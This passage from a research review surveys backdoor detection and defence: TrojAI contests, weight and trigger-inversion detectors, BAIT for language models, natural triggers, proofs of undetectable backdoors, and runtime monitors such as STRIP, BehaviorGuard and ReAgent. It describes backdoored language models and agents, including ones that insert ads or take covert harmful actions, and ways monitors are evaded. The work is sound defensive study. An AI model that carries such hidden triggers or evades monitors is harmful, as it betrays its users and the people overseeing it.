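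A detector with a high AUC may still not be useful in practice. About half of the TrojAI models had a backdoor, but the share is probably far smaller among the models a buyer would check. Most alarms could then be false, as with the judge that checks household plans.

### Reading the weights

The public training sets made it possible to learn what a backdoor looks like in the weights, without running the model on any input. One sign is simple enough to check by hand. In the last layer of a classifier, each class has its own row of weights, and its score is the sum

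w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + …

plus a constant, where the h values are the activity of the previous layer. In most image networks these values cannot be negative. The target class has to win for any image that contains the trigger, whatever else the image shows, so training builds up large positive weights in its row. In the stop-sign example, the weight from the trigger-sensitive unit to "speed limit" grew to 8.

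A team from the University of California, San Diego, added up each row and looked for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the full range. If nine of the sums range from 0.9 to 1.2 and the tenth is 3.1, the gap is 1.9 and the full range is 2.2, so Q is 0.86. The test suits triggers that work on every class. A class-conditional trigger should leave a weaker trace, because the model has to assign only one additional kind of image to the target class.

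Most teams used more features. They calculated the minimum, maximum, average and spread of the weights in each layer, along with quantities that describe the layer's overall structure, and trained a second model on these features to separate clean networks from backdoored ones. Such a detector is quick once trained, and one took about ten minutes in total for the models it evaluated in the first reinforcement learning round.

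Comparing individual weights is harder because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the network's list of weights but not the function it computes. Two networks that start training from different random weights will therefore store similar features in different places.

One team dealt with this by sorting the weights in each layer by value. Reese and colleagues report that, on models from a separate 2022 detection contest, all trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign networks. Sorting worsened detection on TrojAI models that had been fine-tuned from existing networks, in one case reducing the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, because the neurons of those models were already in a common order and sorting removed that information.

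Subtracting the original network's weights from those of a fine-tuned model helps detect backdoors because it leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning. In a question-answering round, this raised the AUC of a weight-based detector from 0.90 to 0.97.

### Scores by kind of model

The table gives AUC scores for several methods in different TrojAI rounds. A "linear" detector adds up selected weights, each multiplied by a learned factor, and a "statistics" detector uses summaries of each layer.

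| Round | Method | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds, 2020–21 | Trigger inversion | 0.90–0.92 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | Weights, linear | 0.99 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | Trigger inversion | 0.95 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | Weights, linear | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | Trigger inversion | 0.93 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | Weights, statistics | 0.75 |
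| Object detectors, February 2023 | Weights, linear | 0.52 |
| LavaWorld agents, July 2023 | Weights, linear | 1.00 |
| Randomized LavaWorld agents, August 2023 | Weights, statistics | 0.95 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | Weights, linear | 0.97 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | Inversion of the target text | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds show the main weakness of weight analysis. The August 2022 round used one dataset and two architectures, and the linear detector did as well as trigger inversion. The February 2023 models were more varied, and the same approach did no better than guessing. Trigger inversion did only slightly worse than before, presumably because it tests each model's own behaviour and does not need the model to resemble earlier ones.

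Inversion had to become much faster to meet the time limits in these rounds. Existing methods took about 50 hours per model on average, while the August 2022 rules allowed ten minutes. An object detector predicts many boxes per image, and the trigger could affect any of them. The team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts first searched for a trigger that changes all the boxes at once, then repeatedly dropped the boxes that responded least. This cut the time to a few hundred seconds.

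Weight analysis also seems to get harder as models grow. Reese and colleagues found that detection was less accurate in larger networks when the dataset and type of trigger were held constant. A backdoor in a large network can be spread over many tiny weight changes, whereas one in a small network requires large changes to a few weights. But the detector also has more features to learn from the same number of examples in a larger network, so its lower accuracy may be due to the small training set rather than a better-hidden backdoor.

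The high scores for agents came under very different conditions from the failures on Breakout. Kiourti and colleagues examined single agents without any reference models. TrojAI's teams had more than 200 labelled agents from the same environment in each of the two lava rounds, and some of the networks were very small. A buyer of one agent would normally have no comparable set of labelled agents.

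One detector for agents, from a team led by SRI International, a research institute, measured how strongly each part of an ordinary observation affected the agent's choice of action and its estimate of future reward. It did not use the trigger or the weights directly. Nearby lava made clean agents less likely to move forward. Backdoored agents had been rewarded for entering lava, and they lacked this aversion even when no trigger was present. The detector had an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld agents.

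### Searching through words

Trigger inversion is harder for text because words can't be changed in small steps. No word lies halfway between "mercury" and "magic", so the algorithm has no slope to follow. Trying every possible trigger is also impractical, because the vocabulary of BERT, a language model from 2018, has 30,522 tokens, which gives about 28 trillion three-token sequences.

PICCOLO, another method from the Purdue team, replaces the unknown word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. The search gradually increases the weights of words that push the model towards a wrong answer. This usually produces a list of likely trigger words rather than the exact phrase, so PICCOLO then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It had an AUC of around 0.9 on 3,839 models, including models from three TrojAI rounds.

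For large language models, the same group developed BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A poisoned model learns to complete the attacker's fixed text when given the first word, much as the TrojAI model completed its trigger phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". For every word in the vocabulary, BAIT adds that word to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words each time, with high probability. If one starting word reliably leads to the same sentence whatever the prompt is about, the model probably has a backdoor.

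BAIT reached an AUC of 1.00 in the April 2024 round and averaged 0.98 in a wider evaluation on 125 models, where older methods averaged 0.61. Three of these models were closed and available only through OpenAI's service, so BAIT does not need the weights.

Even so, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem. The perfect score doesn't contradict that view, because the round had only 12 test models and its backdoors produced fixed responses, which the test team itself considered very easy to detect. The team later planted a backdoor that answers the user's question correctly and then advertises an invented product. The model wrote new advertisements to suit each question, so there was no single sentence to recover.

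### Detectors outside their own round

A detector can score well by learning the peculiarities of its training models. To check for this, TrojAI's test team ran the detectors from the February 2021 image round on the public models and on two hidden sets, the test and holdout sets. Three early submissions by one team did very well on the public models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next submission did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, which suggests that it relied less on accidental features. Detectors did not score noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so teams had apparently not learned the test set through repeated submissions.

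The organisers also tested detectors from three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from the other two. All three rounds had the same task, yet most detectors that did well in their own round did much worse in the others. One December 2020 detector did well on its own round's models but poorly on the earlier and later ones. The team with the best results had February 2021 detectors that also did well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December 2020 models. Its submissions had become more general with each round.

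Checking a model before buying it is like testing a detector on models from another round. The attacker chooses the architecture, the data and the trigger, and has no reason to choose ones in the inspector's reference set. Scores within a round are therefore closer to a best case than to what a buyer should expect.

Moving to another kind of data was harder still. Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that work on images often fail on language, and that the teams had to do substantial work to adapt even the same general idea. Trigger inversion, for example, began as a search for a patch of pixels, but later had to handle thousands of boxes, then mixtures of words, and finally the model's own output.

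Some detectors transferred successfully. BAIT scored 1.00 on a revised version of the language-model round at the first attempt, without any adjustment. The SRI team's detector for agents had an AUC of 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld after training only on LavaWorld. However, the trigger makes the agent walk into lava in both environments, so the same missing aversion to lava reveals the backdoor. An agent with a different hidden goal, such as going to the wrong object in Colorful Memory, would not show that sign.

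## Do models have triggers that nobody planted?

A model can respond to a pattern as if it were a trigger even though nobody tampered with the model or its training data. Backdoor detectors that search for planted triggers can also find these natural triggers, which causes some of their false alarms.

### How a clean model acquires a trigger

Training rewards any feature that predicts the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network trained on photographs in which most cows stand on grass. The network can label many of these photographs correctly by detecting the grass, and it may then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

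The calculation for trigger words applies here too. Suppose 900 of the training photographs with grass show cows and 100 show something else. If grass were the only clue, the model would learn to give "cow" a probability of 900 / (900 + 100) = 0.9 whenever grass is present. A planted trigger has almost no counterexamples, so the probability of its target label gets closer to 1.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found features that are not part of an object but are enough on their own to produce its label. Khaddaj and colleagues note that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and that adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to label an image "deer".

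Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) report the broadest search for natural triggers in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They looked for natural counterparts to 20 kinds of planted backdoor in 56 clean models from the internet, and found 315, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong label for 93.8% of 50,000 test images. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the verdict on 90% of reviews, possibly because of the name of the review website Rotten Tomatoes.

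Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the datasets. Unlike grass, some of them are not shortcuts that a person would recognise. The researchers found the patch by optimisation, much as in trigger inversion, and such a patch can look as meaningless as an adversarial one. They count it as a backdoor because the same change works on most inputs without altering what a person would see in them.

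### TrojAI's search in ordinary models

The TrojAI test team had a practical reason to look for natural triggers in its clean models: a detector that found one might lose points for reporting a real weakness. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability", because "trojan" implies intent.

The team first looked for clean models that many detectors misclassified as backdoored. It took the best detector from each competing group and marked a clean model as a candidate if at least half of these detectors misclassified it. Across the first 12 rounds, which included text models, this produced 126 candidates among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in most rounds, but three rounds had only one or two candidates each.

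To find what the candidates had in common, the team compared their training settings with those of 10,000 random, equally sized groups of clean models. In some rounds, the candidates had undergone stronger adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples to make a model resist them. In one text round, half of the candidates came from a single dataset of grocery reviews, out of 11 datasets. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and many models with the same settings were not difficult for detectors. The team also tested many settings in each round, so a few would have stood out by chance. The comparison identifies models that are difficult for detectors, but it does not establish that they contain natural triggers.

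In a second experiment, the team searched for the triggers directly. It took clean and backdoored models from its last round of image classifiers, which labelled traffic signs, and optimised a patch to make each model give a consistent wrong label. The patch was either on the sign or in the top right corner of the picture, and came in three sizes. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of its area, like the polygons the team had planted as triggers. The team repeated each search five times from different random starting points.

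Large patches in the corner worked on almost every model, but this is weak evidence of natural triggers, because a patch of that size can act as a second sign. Small patches in the corner typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign did better, succeeding more than 80% of the time in some backdoored models.

Many of those very successful patches were the planted triggers. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of the very successful patches led to that trigger's target class, and most looked like the original polygon. After the team removed patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models gave similar results. None of the remaining small patches on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time.

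The team also checked whether covering part of the sign alone caused the errors. Small patches showing random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. Black patches sometimes did better, but optimised patches were the most effective at every size. The models were therefore responding to the pattern, not just to part of the sign being covered.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores, and that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. This holds for their traffic signs but not everywhere, as the 93.8% patch shows. The difference probably comes from the models. TrojAI's models had some training against adversarial examples, and their images showed signs pasted at random onto street scenes, so the background could not become a shortcut. Photographs collected from the web contain many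 more accidental associations.

A third study by the team looked for weaknesses in a classifier of satellite images. The motivating example was a network that has learnt to associate football pitches with schools. An army that built a pitch on its base could then disguise the base as a school. The team did not test pitches. It used information that came with the images, such as the time of day, the location and the cloud cover, and measured how the error rate for each class changed with it:

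z = (p − p') / √( p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n') )

Here p and p' are the error rates in two groups of n and n' images, and p* is the error rate in both groups combined. If the network gets 20% of 400 morning images and 40% of 1,600 other images wrong, z is about −7.5, far beyond what chance would normally produce. For military facilities, the team found a score of −14.3 for images taken between 8:00 and 9:00.

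That score is less informative than it looks. The team tried many time windows and reported the most extreme one. The method also assumes that the attributes are independent, but satellites may photograph certain regions at certain hours, so an apparent effect of time could be an effect of place. Raising the error rate is also a weaker effect than forcing one label.

There is less evidence about natural triggers in language models. Reese and colleagues found very little research on them and expect them to be subtle and hard to isolate. Their own experiments covered only planted triggers. For example, a Gemma-2 model with the planted trigger word "thick" gave that word more attention (the weight a model puts on earlier words) than a clean model did. The comparison used only five prompts per trigger. Researchers could apply the same method to natural triggers, but these experiments don't estimate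 how common such triggers are.

### What a small patch proves

If an inspector finds a small patch that forces a model to predict one class, an attacker could exploit that weakness whatever its origin, so a cautious buyer might reject the model. But the patch does not prove that anyone tampered with the model, which matters if the buyer wants to accuse the supplier.

*EX-RAY* (2021) describes a way to tell natural triggers from planted ones. The method finds the smallest set of features that distinguish the original class from the target class, and compares them with the features in the suspicious patch. If a patch that makes the model classify birds as deer consists of antler-like features, it is probably natural. If it is a yellow square, which has nothing to do with either animal, someone probably planted it. On thousands of models, including some from three TrojAI rounds, the method removed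 78% to 100% of the false alarms from one leading scanner, but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

The method depends on the assumption that attackers choose triggers unrelated to the target class. An attacker who knew this could plant antlers.

False alarms have also received too little attention. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all studies of defences test only backdoored models and do not report how often the defence flags a clean one. TrojAI, which also scored detectors on clean models, is an exception.

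### Can planted and natural features be told apart?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that planted triggers cannot be told apart from natural features of the data without assumptions about the data or the attack. To support this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in the ImageNet training images. The edited images were plausible and kept their correct label, "cat", but networks trained on them tended to label other things wearing hats as cats.

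Suppose an animal shelter photographs its cats in hats for a Christmas campaign, and the pictures end up in a training set. Elsewhere, an attacker deliberately adds the same pictures to an otherwise identical set. The two sets contain the same files, so the same training produces the same network. Any detector that examines only the files or the network must therefore give the same result in both cases, and in one of them it will be wrong about whether someone planted the trigger. Getting both cases right requires knowing how the pictures got into the set, which neither the files nor the weights record.

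The argument is sound, but inspectors usually know more than it assumes. If one cat photograph in 1,000 normally shows a hat, but one in 20 does in the dataset, an inspector has reason to be suspicious. A record of who supplied the pictures would be even more useful. The tennis ball is a weaker example than the hat, because "tennis ball" is a reasonable label for a picture that contains one.

Existing defences make assumptions of this kind, often without stating them. Khaddaj and colleagues list four, each of which can fail:

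| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples produce different activity inside the network | The attacker designs the poison so that the activity overlaps |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | The task depends on rare features |

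Their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, has an advantage over these because any stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the planted one, so a defender has reason to worry about it first. They removed the training images that contributed most to the strongest feature and retrained the network. In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11% and 76% before the removal and between 83% and 85% after it. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 to 3 points. The method required training 100,000 networks per experiment, which is more computation than most users can manage.

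Pichler and colleagues turned the need for assumptions into a theorem. Their detector has the training data and even knows the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than any real inspector knows. It has to work against every attack whose examples differ sufficiently from clean ones. If the error rate is to be at most α, the number of training examples N must satisfy

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/2α) )

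Here |X| is the number of different possible examples, and β sets how much the clean and poisoned data may overlap. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the formula requires at least 12 examples for a table with ten yes-or-no columns, which has 1,024 possible rows. That many examples are easy to collect. For a greyscale image of 28×28 pixels, which has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, it requires more than 10⁹⁴³ examples. Roughly speaking, the detector has to find examples that occur too often, and it can't do that if no image appears twice.

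The theorem rules out a detector that works for all data and all attacks, but not one for small patches on traffic signs. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have succeeded.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases a detector cannot find a backdoor even if its designer knows the attacker's method. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

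"Undetectable" has a precise meaning here. No efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. The results cover different models and observers:

| Models | What the observer can use | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
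| Any classifier | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Models trained with random Fourier features, an older method that feeds randomly chosen waves into a simple classifier | The weights and the training data | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard |
| Networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen ReLU units | The weights and the training data | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a large random network is hard |

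The first result applies to a broad range of models but does not cover an inspector who reads the weights. The other two cover that inspector, even if the trainer reveals the random numbers used in training, but they apply only to simple models. None of the three proves that a backdoor in an ordinary deep network can escape an inspector with full access. They also concern input changes that depend on a secret key and differ from input to input, so their guarantees do not extend to a fixed yellow square.

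*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a 2024 study extended the theory to backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models that are undetectable even to observers with full access, but under a much stronger cryptographic assumption. The 2026 paper aims for statistical undetectability, which would hold however much computing power the observer has.

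An attacker who can only poison data is less able to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Poisoning can plant such a rule only if training can learn it from examples. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough, a defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and obtain a working copy of the rule. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack and reconstruction either both succeeded or both stayed at chance. The backdoors from 2022 avoid this limit because the attacker tampers with the randomness of training or with the model itself.

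The proof is of limited help to someone inspecting a model before use, because it covers how to reconstruct a rule but not how to discover that one exists. The defender needs examples already known to contain the trigger, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not provide them.

### Neutralising a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

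Their idea comes from a method for correcting a faulty program without finding out which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and uses the program to compute x + u, then y − u, and finally the sum of the two answers. The random number cancels out, so the result should be x + y. The probability that all three answers are correct is about 0.85³, or 61%. If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, that result will be wrong at most about 1% of the time.

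The same approach can work on a model with a backdoor. If the attacker has prepared a wrong answer for one particular input, the defender can run the model on random inputs and calculate the answer for the original input from the results. Adding a little noise to the input, a common defence against adversarial examples, is less secure because the noisy versions all stay close to the original, and an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all the inputs nearby.

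The defence requires a known relation between the correct answers for different inputs, like the one that lets u cancel out. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that it works when the correct labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a class that includes shallow decision trees). This assumption is about the task, not the model, so an attacker cannot break it by building a cleverer backdoor. But the method is hard to apply to photographs, because nobody knows a formula that gives the label of a stop sign from the labels of random other pictures. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

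## Can a model be protected while it is running?

Before a model is used, an inspector has to look for a trigger that nobody has presented yet. Once the model is running, an attacker has to present the trigger to use the backdoor, which gives the user something to detect. The user can keep the suspect model and check its inputs, internal activity or actions as they occur. This requires a record of normal operation, which the user can make without knowing the trigger. But the checks have to be fast, and nearly everything they examine is harmless.

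### Blending an image with others

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on an ordinary trigger working whatever else is in the picture. When an image arrives, the method makes several copies and blends each with a different clean image. In the paper's example, a handwritten 8 is blended separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the network gives the four blends different labels. If the 8 has a trigger in the corner, the network labels all four blends as 7, the target class.

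The method measures how uncertain the network is about each blend by calculating the entropy of its output:

H = −Σ yᵢ · log₂ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. Suppose a blend of an ordinary digit gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes. Its entropy is 0.5 · 1 + 0.3 · 1.74 + 0.2 · 2.32, or about 1.49. A blend with a trigger might get 0.999 for the target class and 0.001 for another, which gives an entropy of about 0.01. The method averages the entropy over all the blends of an input and flags the input if the average is below a threshold. The user needs only clean images to set the threshold. They fit a bell curve to the average entropies of these images and choose the value that 1% of clean images would fall below.

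Gao and colleagues tested five combinations of dataset and trigger, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images and 100 blends per image. With the false alarm rate set to 1%, the method missed no triggered images in four combinations and 1.85% in the fifth, a nine-pixel square on handwritten digits.

Digits were probably harder because the entropy measures how uncertain the network is about each blend, not how much its predictions differ between blends. If the network is almost certain that one blend is a 5 and another is a 3, both have low entropy. Clean digits had an average entropy of only about 0.2, compared with about 1 for CIFAR-10 photographs, which left less room for a threshold to separate clean images from triggered ones.

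The method also detected triggers that defeat a search for a small mask, including a faint Hello Kitty overlay and ten different triggers in one network. For the overlay, the lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.0035 and the highest for a triggered image was 0.0024. A threshold between these values makes no errors, but a defender would need to have seen triggered images to know where to put it. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and checking them added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 needed to classify the sign.

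The method assumes that a trigger works whatever else is in the image, and class-conditional triggers break that assumption. If a patch works only on aeroplanes, blending the aeroplane with a truck weakens the features that the backdoor also needs, so the label can change as it would for a clean image. Gao and colleagues planted a trigger that worked on 98% of images from seven classes but on only 12% to 20% from two others. Prediction entropy still differed overall between triggered and clean images, but they concede that the method appears ineffective for a user who has no triggered examples to compare.

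Blending may also erase a faint trigger. In a small test in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), STRIP detected none of 20 images with an invisible trigger. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that an attacker who prepares for STRIP can nearly eliminate the difference in entropy between clean and triggered images.

### Unusual activity inside an agent

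One way to protect a reinforcement learning agent while it is running is to remove anything unfamiliar from each observation before the agent acts on it. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, tested an earlier filter of this kind on the Atari game Breakout. It removed the trigger when that was a white square in the corner of the screen, but failed when the trigger was a missing tile in the wall, because missing tiles are normal in the game. It also took several days to run.

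They therefore looked at the network's activity instead. Their agent had to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding lava. The trigger was a cross of lava squares, similar to the one in TrojAI's Randomized LavaWorld, and it made the agent walk into the lava. Neurons in the policy network responded differently to the cross than to the goal, even though the cross was made of ordinary lava squares.

To build a detector, Vyas and colleagues recorded the activity of neurons in 10,000 runs without the trigger and noted a normal range for each neuron. The best version used the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles. Even without the trigger, about 4% of neurons are outside their range at any moment, so the detector raises an alarm only if the number outside exceeds a second threshold.

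The detector caught 92% of the runs with a trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best of nine sets of ranges, each tried with 80 thresholds, and the researchers needed triggered runs to identify the best set. The detector also classifies a run only after it is complete, when the agent may already have entered the lava. Vyas and colleagues suggest that an alarm could hand control to a person, but they did not test this or measure how much reward it would save.

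### Drift in the choice of actions

BehaviorGuard, the defence by Yu and colleagues, does intervene during a run. It monitors the probabilities that the policy gives to the available actions and calculates a drift score at every step:

drift = ½ · Σ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the current probability of action k, and μₖ and σₖ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. Suppose a game has four actions, each with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.2 give a drift of 0.75. If a trigger raises one action's probability to 0.97 and lowers the others to 0.01 each, the drift is 34.6.

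BehaviorGuard raises an alarm when the drift exceeds the 95th percentile of clean scores, which happens on about one ordinary step in 20. It acts only after five alarms in a row. If alarms were independent, five in a row would happen by chance about three times in ten million, but neighbouring frames are similar, so the real rate must be higher. BehaviorGuard then replaces the agent's action half the time with the action that was most common at the same point in clean runs.

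The table gives average scores for the Atari games and win rates in per cent for the three two-player games.

| Game | No trigger, no defence | No trigger, defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 465 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 775 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 1,673 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 18.5 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7 | 51.0 | 18.3 | 47.8 |
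| Sumo | 33.0 | 33.3 | 15.9 | 36.6 |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9 | 49.4 | 18.8 | 49.7 |

BehaviorGuard restored nearly all of the lost performance and caused almost no loss when there was no trigger. In two cooperative settings, where one backdoored agent can ruin a team's work, it raised win rates from 22% and 36% to 97% and 94%. Its detection AUC was above 0.90 in every Atari game, and in the two-player games it detected 88% to 92% of triggered runs at a 1% false alarm rate. The two-player version also tracks how quickly the distribution of drift scores changes, because an opponent's behaviour makes even a clean agent's actions vary. Without this addition, detection fell to about half.

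Some recovered scores are surprisingly high. In Breakout, the agent scored 16% more with both the trigger and the defence than with neither. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to a regularising effect. But the reference action depends only on the time elapsed, not on where the ball is, and the agent still chooses half of the actions after an alarm. This mixture seems unlikely to play better than the undisturbed agent, so another team should repeat the experiment.

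Yu and colleagues also say that BehaviorGuard may need recalibration when the agent meets new opponents or its policy changes, and that they have not yet tested it against attackers who deliberately keep drift low.

### Steps unlike any on record

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, assume that the user cannot see the agent's weights or action probabilities, only what it observes and does. They first record 20,000 runs in a clean environment and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. The uncertainty is low for steps similar to recorded ones and high for unfamiliar ones. In the simplest case, with one recorded step and no noise, the uncertainty at distance d from that step is

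1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²)

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades. At a distance of half ℓ it is 0.22, and at twice ℓ it is 0.98.

The model needs a complete run as input, but the later steps have not happened yet. To score each step as it occurs, PolicyGuard joins the run so far to the endings of recorded clean runs, calculates the current step's uncertainty for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results.

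PolicyGuard's average AUC was 0.86 across three Atari games and four two-player games with simulated robots. Against Q-Incept, the attack that keeps rewards within their natural range, it detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, and wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary steps. Attacks designed to evade PolicyGuard either failed to implant a working backdoor or made the agent noticeably worse at normal play.

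Guo and Huang adapted STRIP to agents for comparison. STRIP did slightly better than PolicyGuard on the Atari games, with an average AUC of 0.90, but it needs the action probabilities. Its AUC fell to 0.48, no better than guessing, when the agent was a program that switched to a losing policy when it detected the patch. STRIP's blending probably altered the patch so much that the program no longer recognised it. PolicyGuard scored 0.87 on the same games because it uses the agent's resulting behaviour.

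PolicyGuard only detects suspicious steps, so there is no recovered reward to report. Guo and Huang suggest taking a safe default action after an alarm. They also note that the method needs recordings from a clean environment, and that they tested it only in simulation, where sensors are less noisy than on a real robot.

### Removing the trigger from a robot's view

For vision-language-action models, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, describe a defence that tries to find the trigger in the camera image and paint over it:

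1. It calculates a suspicion score from the model's internal activity and compares it with a threshold from clean runs.
2. If the score is too high, it selects small regions of the image that receive unusually high attention in the later layers.
3. It covers these regions in turn and recalculates the score. A region counts as the trigger only if covering it returns the score to normal.
4. It fills that region in from its surroundings and passes the repaired image to the model.

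If no small region passes the test, the system is meant to stop the robot.

The score depends partly on the uncertainty of each piece of the image, V / (E + 2V), where V is the size of the model's vocabulary and E is a measure of evidence calculated from the activity. In a normal scene, uncertainty varies from piece to piece. A trigger can add so much evidence everywhere that these differences shrink. With V = 100, two pieces with evidence of 100 and 300 have uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20. If a trigger multiplies both amounts by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03.

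Fu and colleagues tested the defence against two attacks on the OpenVLA model in the LIBERO simulator, including one that survives later training on clean data. The trigger reduced task success to zero without the defence, but the robot completed between 84% and 98% of triggered tasks with it, depending on the attack and task set. The defence detected 99.5% of triggered runs for one attack and all of them for the other. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for either attack, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 0.15% under the same conditions. That rate depends on good calibration. In a separate test on stored data, it rose from 2.5% with 40 clean calibration samples to 17% with five.

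Another test used a real robot arm with a different model, π0.5, and a purple wooden block as the trigger. Each condition had 30 runs. The trigger reduced success to one run each for putting toy strawberries in a bowl and stacking blocks. The defence raised this to 15 and 24 runs, compared with 17 and 28 for the same backdoored model without the trigger. Most of the remaining strawberry failures therefore had little to do with the trigger. A clean model succeeded in 26 strawberry runs, so the poisoning had also reduced performance without the trigger.

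The defence works only for visual triggers in a compact region, and it needs access to the model's internal activity. Fu and colleagues do not claim protection against filters over the whole image, triggers that are part of an object the robot needs, triggers in the instruction, large changes in the surroundings, or attackers who imitate normal activity. The defence therefore does not cover the word "magic" in an instruction, which worked better as a trigger than an object did in *AttackVLA*. Cluttered scenes remain difficult even when the trigger is one the defence covers, because painting over it can remove something useful next to it.

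### Comparing thoughts, actions and instructions

Many text-driven agents write a short explanation, called a thought, before each action. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence called ReAgent that uses these thoughts. At each step, the agent's own language model checks whether the action matches the thought. When the task is finished, the model reconstructs the user's instruction from the thoughts alone and compares it with the actual instruction.

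An attacker can make the agent take a harmful action while its thought stays normal, but the first check tests for that mismatch. If the thought also mentions the harmful action, the action will probably appear in the reconstructed instruction, where the second check can detect it.

Li and colleagues used ordinary words such as "update" and "sneaker" as triggers in tests of agents that managed files, edited databases and shopped online. The table gives the range across three language models, in per cent.

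| Task | Undetected attacks, action only | Undetected attacks, thought and action | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 24–47 | 24–30 | 3–6 |
| Databases | 2–33 | 4–10 | 5–10 |
| Shopping | 10–48 | 12–37 | 12–24 |

Shopping had the most false alarms, perhaps because the requests are loosely worded. In one case, the user asked for something "below $40.00", the reconstruction had "within my price range", and the model treated these as different. The shopping backdoor, which always chose Adidas when the user asked for sneakers, was also hard to detect because buying Adidas sneakers fulfils the request.

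The language models in these tests are old, and newer ones may make better judges. In an additional test with GPT-4o on the file tasks, 12% of attacks went undetected and 6% of normal runs caused false alarms.

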